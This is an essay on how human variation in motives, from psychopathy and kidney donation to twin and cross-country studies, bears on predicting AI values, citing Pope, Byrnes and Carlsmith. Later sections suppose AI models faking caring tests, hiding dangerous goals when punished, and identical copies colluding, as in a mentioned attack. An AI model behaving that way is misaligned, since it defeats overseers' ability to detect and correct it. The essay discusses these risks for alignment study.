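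The researchers also asked some participants to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, and to choose between keeping money and giving it up for someone on the list. People usually give up less for those further down, roughly according to this formula:

*v* = *V*₀ / (1 + *kN*)

Here *v* is the amount someone would give up for person number *N*, *V*₀ is the amount before any discount for distance, and *k* is how quickly their generosity falls as *N* rises. If *V*₀ is $85, someone with a *k* of 0.04 would give up $17 for person number 100, and someone with a *k* of 0.01 would give up $42.50. People who had given a kidney to a stranger had a *k* about a quarter of the comparison group's. So the donors cared more than usual about distant people, but still favoured their friends.

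The altruists may have wanted to live up to their reputation, since the researchers recruited them through organisations such as donor programmes and a fund that honours heroes. The comparison group was also younger and better educated, though the altruists still stood out on honesty-humility against matched samples from a much larger database.

*Psychopathy and Pride* casts doubt on the idea that psychopaths and altruists are opposite ends of a single scale. In several samples, people who behaved more antisocially also behaved more heroically, possibly because both take fearlessness. Someone brave enough to run into a burning house may still cheat a business partner. Kidney donation is different because donors have a long time to think about it, and their concern for the recipient may gradually outweigh their fear.

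### Differences within and between countries

Culture can't explain all the variation in human motives, since a psychopath and a kidney donor may have grown up on the same street. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) surveyed about 80,000 people in 76 countries to measure how much nationality matters.

They measured altruism partly by asking how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros, or a similar sum in local terms, people would donate. For patience, most of the score came from choices between money today and more money in a year. For trust, they asked whether people assume that others have only the best intentions. They then calculated how much of the variation between individuals was due to differences between countries:

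| Preference | Share between countries | Share if answers were very unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 12.3% | 37% |
| Trust | 8.2% | 25% |
| Patience | 13.5% | 41% |
| Revenge and punishing unfairness | 7.0% | 21% |

Careless answers make people within a country look more different than they are, but mostly cancel out in the national average. The last column is adjusted for this, on the assumption that only a third of the measured variation is real, which Falk and colleagues consider very pessimistic.

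If the first figure for altruism is right, the typical difference between two people from different countries is only about 7% larger than between two people from the same country. On the pessimistic assumption, it is about 26% larger. Average altruism in the most and least altruistic countries still differs by at least one standard deviation.

These results count against the idea that human values vary mainly because of culture, as comparing the Jains with Genghis Khan's Mongols might suggest. However, the survey was about money, favours and grudges, and societies may disagree far more about whom it is acceptable to kill. The questions were also hypothetical, although the researchers chose ones that predicted how people behaved in experiments with real stakes.

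### Genes and upbringing

Twin studies try to separate the effects of genes and upbringing. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike, genes are probably the reason.

Suppose scores for callousness have a correlation of 0.60 between identical twins and 0.35 between fraternal twins. The simplest way to estimate *heritability*, the share of the variation that is due to genetic differences, is to double the gap:

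2 × (0.60 − 0.35) = 0.50

The environment the twins share, such as their home, then accounts for 0.60 − 0.50, or 0.10. The remaining 0.40 comes from experiences they don't share and from measurement error.

Viding, Blair and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds*, used teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of British twins. They found that genes accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between the average child and the 612 children with very high scores for callous-unemotional traits. Antisocial behaviour was much more heritable in callous children than in others.

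Estimates of how much genes contribute to psychopathic traits vary with age and method. *Is Psychopathy Genetic?* (Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy, 2011) cites a twin study in which genes explained about half of the variation in self-reported traits. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* (Tuvblad, Fanti and colleagues, 2016) emphasised both genes and the environment that twins share. The traits may also be less unified than the term "psychopathy" implies. *Genetic and environmental aetiology of the dimensions of Callous-Unemotional traits* (Henry, Pingault and colleagues, 2015) found that being uncaring and being unemotional were partly separate in 16-year-olds, so a teenager who shows little feeling may still care about people.

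A heritability of two-thirds means that genetic differences account for two-thirds of the variation in callousness among children in a particular population, not two-thirds of any one child's callousness. If every child had the same upbringing, heritability would rise, because genes would explain more of the differences that remained. Genes build legs, but the number of legs people have is hardly heritable, because most people with fewer than two have lost a leg through accident or illness. A highly heritable trait also isn't necessarily permanent, since short sight is highly heritable and glasses correct it.

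Genes can also act through upbringing. Parents may hug a child less if he never seems to enjoy it, and a twin study could count the effects as genetic. *Role of Callous and Unemotional (CU) Traits on the Development of Youth* mentions this problem and cites Viding's view that researchers had not identified any genes for psychopathy. Larger studies have since linked some genetic variants to antisocial behaviour in general, but each variant has a tiny effect.

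Some of the best evidence on severe early deprivation comes from Romanian orphanages. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers randomly assigned 136 young children to good foster care or to the usual care, which often meant staying in an institution. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues reported in 2015 that children who had lived in institutions were later more callous and unemotional than children who never had. Boys assigned to foster care had lower scores than boys assigned to the usual care, but girls showed no clear benefit. Random assignment makes this better evidence than most research on upbringing, though a benefit that appears in only one sex could be due to chance.

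Adoption studies can show whether warm parenting helps when parents and children don't share genes. Luke Hyde and colleagues followed 561 adopted children and reported in 2016 that toddlers were more callous if their biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour, even though the mothers had little or no contact with them. Praise and encouragement from adoptive mothers weakened this link. Nobody knows how many of these toddlers will become callous adults, but the result suggests that a child can inherit a risk of callousness and still benefit from warm parenting. This is compatible with Byrnes's theory that some people are born with weaker social rewards, as long as upbringing can partly compensate for that weakness.

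### What nearly everyone shares

Twin studies explain differences between people, so we can't use them to study motives that everyone has in equal strength. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argues in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) that there must be many such motives, because evolution makes complex mental machinery nearly universal.

If a new emotion needed six genes, and one person in ten carried each of them, only one person in a million would have all six. The genes would hardly ever be useful, so they would not spread. A gene that depends on others can normally spread only after those others are common. Yudkowsky therefore expects people to differ in small adjustments to the same machinery, except for some differences between men and women.

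This is compatible with the existence of psychopaths, because a single mutation can disable machinery that took many genes to build. A few people are much more likely to lack an ordinary drive than to have an elaborate one that nobody else has. If Yudkowsky is right, psychopaths probably don't have a special drive of their own, which gives the removal inference some support. But an ordinary drive could still be unusually strong in them, as Byrnes suspects the drive for dominance is in some sociopaths.

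Commenters on the essay thought the argument was too strong. One pointed out that a gene that depends on a second gene can spread even if only 20% of people carry the second, provided the first does no harm in everyone else. Natural selection would favour it a fifth as strongly, which might be enough. Some traits are also useful only while they are rare. A cheat does well among trusting people and badly among other cheats, so evolution could preserve a minority of cheats indefinitely. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* describes an argument by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending that minor adaptations can spread quickly and have powerful effects. If so, groups of people might differ more than Yudkowsky expects without any new complex machinery.

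Yudkowsky also cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, which includes jokes, stories, marriage rituals, promises and sexual jealousy. The list is good evidence that people everywhere have a lot in common, but not that all of it is innate. For example, people who live together need to make promises whatever their emotions are like.

The evidence on facial expressions is more mixed than Yudkowsky suggests when he writes that people in every known culture show the basic emotions with the same faces. In 2016, Carlos Crivelli and colleagues reported that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea tended to see a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners associate with fear. The islanders presumably still feel fear like everyone else.

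Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to more than half, but no society's members behaved as if they cared only about their own payoff.

People at the extremes also have most of the usual wants. Blair's psychopaths learned to win points as well as anyone else. A psychopath in prison still wants decent food, a comfortable bed and the other prisoners' respect, and he may seek company even if he never becomes attached to anyone. A zealot's hunger strike is a sacrifice only because he still wants to eat, and he probably joined his movement partly for friendship and respect.

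Kidney donors also seem to want much the same things as other people. Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, compared 61 donors with 58 similar people and, contrary to their prediction, found no difference in basic values, though the donors expressed more concern about harm. A study this small could miss a small difference, but the result suggests that someone can be extraordinarily generous without having unusual values.

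A few people lack one of the common wants. Some are born unable to feel pain, so they have no physical pain to avoid, and some people with schizoid personality disorder have little desire for company. But psychologists have never described anyone who had none of the common wants and cared only about, say, the number of red bricks in the world.

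## Does that variation make people a worse guide to AI?

According to the spread inference, the differences among people are a reason to distrust human evidence about AI. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued almost the opposite in 2022. They think researchers have neglected human evidence, and Pope saw the variation among people as an advantage.

### Billions of examples

Many pessimists compare AI training with evolution. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but the people it produced invented contraception. Similarly, a developer who trains an AI to do one thing may end up with an AI that pursues a different goal.

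Pope thinks this is the wrong comparison. Evolution shaped the brain's reward system and the way it learns, and each person then acquires values through experience. Training an AI is more like the second stage, in which a learning system, its rewards and its experiences together produce a set of values. We also have far more examples of that stage, since billions of people have grown up with slightly different brains, rewards and surroundings, while the human species evolved only once.

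In predicting how an AI's goals will relate to its training, Pope gave about 66% of the weight to human learning, about 4% to evolution, and the remaining 30% to everything else, including economics, politics and existing results from machine learning. He said he hadn't thought about these figures very deeply. They also look dated, because researchers have since run many experiments on AI models themselves, such as those on emergent misalignment, and this direct evidence now deserves more than a share of that 30%.

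Turner used diamonds to illustrate the case for studying people. Researchers had tried to work out on paper how to build an AI that wanted to create as many diamonds as possible, but it was hard to see how to make the AI care about real diamonds and not just about fooling the sensors that counted them. Turner pointed out that some people already care about real diamonds, so some process must be able to produce a mind like that, even if nobody understands the process yet. Vegans are a more useful example for AI safety, because many of them care about creatures far less powerful than themselves.

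One commenter doubted that this would carry over to a very powerful AI. He thought people treat each other well partly because they have roughly equal power, and pointed out that they treat animals much worse. Someone replied by analogy that no bird can lift a ton, but the principles that keep birds in the air also work for much larger machines. That is true, but engineers had to discover those principles before they could build an airliner, and nobody has yet discovered the equivalent principles behind kindness.

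Turner argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes can't directly make anyone fear death, because the idea of death doesn't form at a predictable place in the brain. He concludes that people must learn many of their values, so an AI with suitable rewards and experiences might be able to learn them too.

Pope wants developers to copy the process that forms human values as closely as they can. In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more accurately than a second painter would, but it leaves out the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint. The painter would reproduce some of these without anyone having to list them. Similarly, copying the process might preserve parts of human values that nobody has thought to write down.

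But the human process also produces psychopaths. A perfect copy of it would sometimes produce one too, so developers would need to know why some people become psychopaths and others don't.

### Ten bits of kindness

Pope argues that variation in how much people care is good news for developers. Suppose 1,024 randomly chosen people enter a knockout tournament in which the more caring person in each pair advances. Finding the winner takes ten rounds, because 2^10 = 1,024. Each round settles one question with two possible answers, which is one *bit* of information, so finding the most caring person takes 10 bits.

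If caring follows a bell curve, the most caring of 1,024 people will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, which is as unusual as a man nearly two metres tall. Ten bits of selection therefore bring a big improvement. Choosing the best flier from the same group would gain nothing, because nobody can fly. Pope argues that if it were very hard to make a mind more caring, people would differ in caring as little as they do in flying.

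The comparison with flying also shows a weakness in the argument. People do not vary at all in their ability to fly, yet engineers built aeroplanes. Variation among people shows what ordinary differences in genes and upbringing can change, which may be quite different from what a designer can change.

Someone replied that the argument works only because humans start out much more caring than a random mind. All possible minds differ far more than people do, so if variation were enough, choosing from them should work even better. But almost none of those minds would care about people at all, so even the best of 1,024 would probably be useless.

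Suppose it would take 1,000 bits to get from a random mind to an ordinary person. Getting to the most caring of 1,024 people would then take 1,010 bits, and Pope's ten bits would be only the last 1%. A language model trained on human writing probably starts with some of the first 1,000 bits, but nobody knows how many.

Each additional bit of selection also brings a smaller gain. Selecting the most caring of about a million people would take 20 bits, and that person would be 4.9 standard deviations above average. With 33 bits, we could select the most caring of the 8 billion people alive, who would be about 6.4 standard deviations above average. Nobody knows whether even that person would be safe with the powers of a superintelligence.

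Choosing people also differs from designing a training process, because we can select for a trait without knowing what causes it. A football club can find a fast runner with a stopwatch, without knowing what makes him fast. To find a caring person, we would need a test as reliable as the stopwatch. If the test's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with real concern for others, the top scorer out of 1,024 people would be about 1.6 standard deviations above average in caring, compared with 3.2 if the test were perfect. If ten of the 1,024 were psychopaths who could fake a perfect score, the top scorer might well be one of them.

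AI developers can also use selection, by training several versions of a model and keeping the one that behaves best. But their test has the same problem, and an AI that recognised it could fake it too. To make *every* version more caring, developers would need to know which parts of the training to change.

### How much of the uncertainty comes from people?

Pope admits that people cover only a small part of the range of possible learning processes. He says evolution covers even less, which is a good reason to prefer evidence from human learning, but not to think that it is enough.

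A simple model can separate this problem from the variation among people. It is only an illustration, and none of these writers proposed it. Suppose we want to predict how much an AI will care about people, measured in human standard deviations, and our best guess is the human average. We could be wrong because the AI resembles an unusual person, or because AIs differ from people in general in ways we don't know about. If these two sources of error are independent, they combine like this:

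total uncertainty² = (variation among people)² + (unknown shift from people to AI)²

The variation among people is 1 by definition. If our uncertainty about the shift is 3, the total is √(1 + 9), or about 3.2. These are the totals for some other values:

| Variation among people | Unknown shift | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

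If everyone were exactly the same, as in the first row, people would be only slightly better evidence about AI than they are in the real world, because the unknown shift would be just as large. Variation causes most of the uncertainty only in the last row, where AIs are so similar to people that predicting one is about as hard as predicting a stranger. So the spread inference is right that variation adds uncertainty, but variation matters most when people are a fairly good guide anyway.

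Studying more people doesn't help much either. If we estimated the human average from ten people, the possible error in that estimate would raise the total from 3.16 to 3.18. With a million people, that extra error would almost disappear, leaving the total at 3.16. Studying more people could never bring the total below 3, because it doesn't show us how AIs differ from people, so Pope's billions of examples are less impressive than they sound.

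The model depends on an AI falling somewhere on the human scale, and it may not. An AI could have goals that no human has had, and a measure of how much it cares about people would then leave out most of what we need to know.

People mainly disagree about the size of the shift. Pope expects a fairly small one. He told Filan that brains and language models work in surprisingly similar ways, because both learn mostly by predicting what comes next, and rewards then direct what they have learned. According to a summary of his *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he expects AIs to occupy a small part of the space of possible minds, as humans do, partly because AIs learn from human writing. Byrnes expects a large shift for the kind of AI he worries about, because he thinks developers won't give it human social rewards.

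In a discussion of *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe to ever generate human values*, a commenter objected that AIs won't by default face anything like the pressures that shaped humans. One of Pope's collaborators answered that Pope planned to work out how human values form and then recreate the important part of that process, rather than imitate evolution and hope it worked. This is a good answer if someone can identify that part.

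We can learn more about the shift from humans to AI by asking why people differ than by counting how common each kind of person is. If a small difference in a child's rewards leads to very different adult values, the much larger differences between a child and an AI could matter a great deal. There is less reason to worry if people end up with similar values despite large differences in how they learn.

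### Psychopaths and people born blind

Psychopathy suggests that small differences can matter a lot. If Byrnes is right about sociopaths, weakening a few social rewards is enough to turn a child who would have been kind into a callous adult.

Pope draws the opposite lesson from people who are born blind. They never receive the rewards that depend on sight, and their brains use the visual areas for other purposes. Evolution also had little chance to correct any problems this caused, since blind people would rarely have survived long enough to have children. Yet people born blind grow up with ordinary human values. Pope concludes that forming human values can't depend on getting every detail of the learning process or the rewards right.

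These two examples are compatible because they involve different rewards. A blind child can't see her mother smile, but she can hear her laugh and feel her hug, so she still learns that pleasing people is nice. In Byrnes's theory, a psychopath can see the smile but doesn't find it very rewarding. So human values may survive the loss of a whole sense but not the loss of a few social rewards.

If so, how an AI differs from a person matters more than how many differences there are. An AI with no body that learned everything from text might still acquire decent values if its training rewarded something like sympathy, while a robot with human senses and a human childhood might not if its training rewarded only results. But the evidence for this is thin. Nobody has directly measured the rewards in a psychopath's brain, so we don't know that the difference from other people is small. Losing nearly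 all of an important signal could be a large change, even if only a small circuit produces it.

Even a psychopath has most of the usual human desires. Pope makes a similar point about someone who loves dogs. If the rewards she gets from dogs were slightly stronger, she would like dogs a bit more, but she wouldn't want to fill the universe with tiny dog faces. He also thinks that if she became enormously powerful, she would be very unlikely to wipe out dogs.

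A critic replied that this example works only because evolution had already built compassion into the reward system. Pope answered that a reward system can't contain compassion and can only reward actions that compassion probably caused. He was encouraged that such a crude method works at all. His answer explains how compassion could develop from simple signals, but it doesn't apply to an AI that has no such signals.

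People also don't always absorb the values their surroundings reward. Another critic gave the example of a gay teenager in a hostile town, who learns from a few bad reactions to pass as straight until he can afford to leave. Those reactions change his behaviour but not what he wants. It's good that they don't change what he wants, but a developer who punishes an AI for showing a dangerous goal could likewise teach it to hide the goal without giving it up.

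### A designer who comes back after 100,000 years

Byrnes agrees with Pope that learning within a lifetime is a better comparison for AI training than evolution is, but he draws a gloomier lesson from that comparison. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he imagines that a designer called Ev created humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to be good at passing on their genes. She gave them brains that could learn and a reward system that seemed sensible, in which injuries hurt and sweet food tasted good. She tested them in Africa, where everything worked well, and then left.

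When Ev returns in 2025, people still have all the rewards she gave them. But they eat ice cream and explore video game landscapes from their bedrooms. Some take Ozempic because they don't like the appetite she designed, and others take contraceptive pills. Byrnes thinks cultures tend to find more and more direct ways to trigger people's rewards, even though most individuals don't want to spend their lives doing that. He worries that chatbots posing as friends will trigger the rewards for human company in the same way.

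Others have pointed out that humans are not extinct and that most still want children, so Ev might be fairly pleased. Byrnes replies that this depends on exactly what she wanted, which is up to whoever tells the story, but she would be surprised either way.

Ev could not have avoided this surprise by testing more people. If she had interviewed everyone alive 100,000 years ago, she would have found generous people and selfish people, but nobody who played video games. People later changed in similar ways because their circumstances changed. The differences among people at one time are therefore a poor guide to how much they might all change in the same way. An advanced AI could change its own circumstances much faster than people did.

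The story is compatible with Pope's point about the dog lover. People in 2025 still love their children, enjoy company and keep dogs. These basic wants have lasted through an enormous increase in human power, but people now satisfy them in very different ways. An AI might similarly keep the wants it had in training but satisfy them in ways its developers didn't foresee, some of which could be disastrous.

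### Would ordinary differences grow?

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the possibility that differences between people would also matter more if one of them could do whatever he liked with the world.

He starts with Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. A superintelligence with all our values except a dislike of boredom might give everyone the same perfect experience, repeated forever, which Yudkowsky would consider worthless. More generally, two sets of values that agree in familiar situations can disagree in extreme ones, and a very powerful mind that searches for the best possible outcome will probably end up with something extreme.

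Carlsmith points out that this argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repetition, or with a pleasant life in a simulation. If slightly wrong values are enough to ruin the future, Yudkowsky and these friends would each ruin it by the other's standards.

Two kinds of utilitarian show how this could happen. A classical utilitarian adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, while a negative utilitarian only wants to reduce suffering. Suppose the world contains 10 units of happiness and 4 of suffering, so the first gives it a score of 6 and the second a score of −4. A new hospital that reduces suffering to 3 would raise both scores by 1, so both people would donate to it. But both would give an empty universe a score of 0, which the classical utilitarian would consider a catastrophe and the negative utilitarian an improvement.

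Most people are not utilitarians of either kind. They might agree more after careful reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. Many people mainly want good things for themselves and their families, which puts them in conflict even if they all want the same kinds of things. Perhaps they would eventually have enough and start to care about everyone else. But if satiation can solve the problem for people, developers might be able to build it into an AI too.

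Carlsmith doesn't think most people would be as bad for the world as an AI that cared only about making paperclips, and he thinks many would be much better. If he is right, slightly wrong values aren't always disastrous, and the argument from fragility may also be too pessimistic about some AIs.

He also thinks the imagined danger comes largely from giving *anyone* complete control of the future. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because nobody is powerful enough to ignore everyone else. On this view, we know how people with varied motives behave when others can resist them, but much less about what most would do with unlimited power. People are therefore a better guide to an AI that works as somebody's assistant than to one that nobody could stop.

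Carlsmith acknowledges that a balance of power isn't enough by itself. If many different AIs held nearly all the power and none of them cared about people, people would probably do badly even if the AIs kept one another in check.

One commenter thought a stronger version of this worry would prove too much, because it would also apply to babies, who all grow up to have slightly different values from ours and take a small share of our power. Yet few of us would be better off if the world had 800 million people instead of 8 billion. He thought adding billions of AIs of roughly human ability might be no worse for him, unless they were warlike or naturally formed a coalition against humans, as copies of a single AI might well do.

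### Why one in a hundred is not a forecast

The human rate of psychopathy may not be a good forecast for AI. If about 1% of people are psychopaths, that doesn't necessarily mean that about 1% of AIs will be too, or that the other 99% can deal with them.

The 1% rate of psychopathy reflects human genes and upbringing, which an AI doesn't have. Even if the same figure applied to AI, it would mean something different. Suppose a company hires 1,000 people who don't know each other. About ten will be psychopaths, and more than 30 would be extremely unlikely. Suppose another company runs 1,000 copies of one AI model, and there was a 1% chance that training would make that model callous. Then there is a 1% chance that every copy is callous, and otherwise none are. The average is ten in both cases, but only the second company could end up with no decent workers to report the callous ones.

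The same difference affects how well individual quirks cancel out in a group. If 100 unrelated people each have one vote, the group's average concern for others will typically be about 0.1 standard deviations from the population average. If the voters are 100 copies of one person, it will typically be a full standard deviation away, the same as if that person had voted alone.

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a debate on LessWrong, one participant imagined a medieval person who took over the world by magic. He thought there was a 50% to 90% chance that this would still be good for human reproduction, which left an alarmingly high chance of failure. He was more optimistic about the real future because he expected power to be shared among many agents whose aims would partly average out. This is reassuring only if the agents have different aims, and a million copies of one AI model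 might all have the same ones.

Copies of a model don't always behave the same way, because they get different instructions and read different things. A few of the agents in the Hugging Face attack held back, but the great majority of those in contact with one another joined in, which we would not expect of unrelated people. Using models from several companies would add some variety, though probably less than we might expect, because the companies train them on much of the same human writing.

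Using identical copies also has an advantage. If an employer finds out that one accountant steals, he learns very little about his other accountants. If a developer finds that one copy of a model steals in certain situations, she knows that the others probably would too, and she can retrain them all at once. But if her tests miss the problem, every copy will still have it.

To get a figure for AI comparable to the human rate of psychopathy, researchers would have to train the same kind of model from scratch many times, with small random differences, and count how many turned out callous. They can do this with small models, but the largest ones cost so much to train that a developer may produce only one before releasing millions of copies of it.
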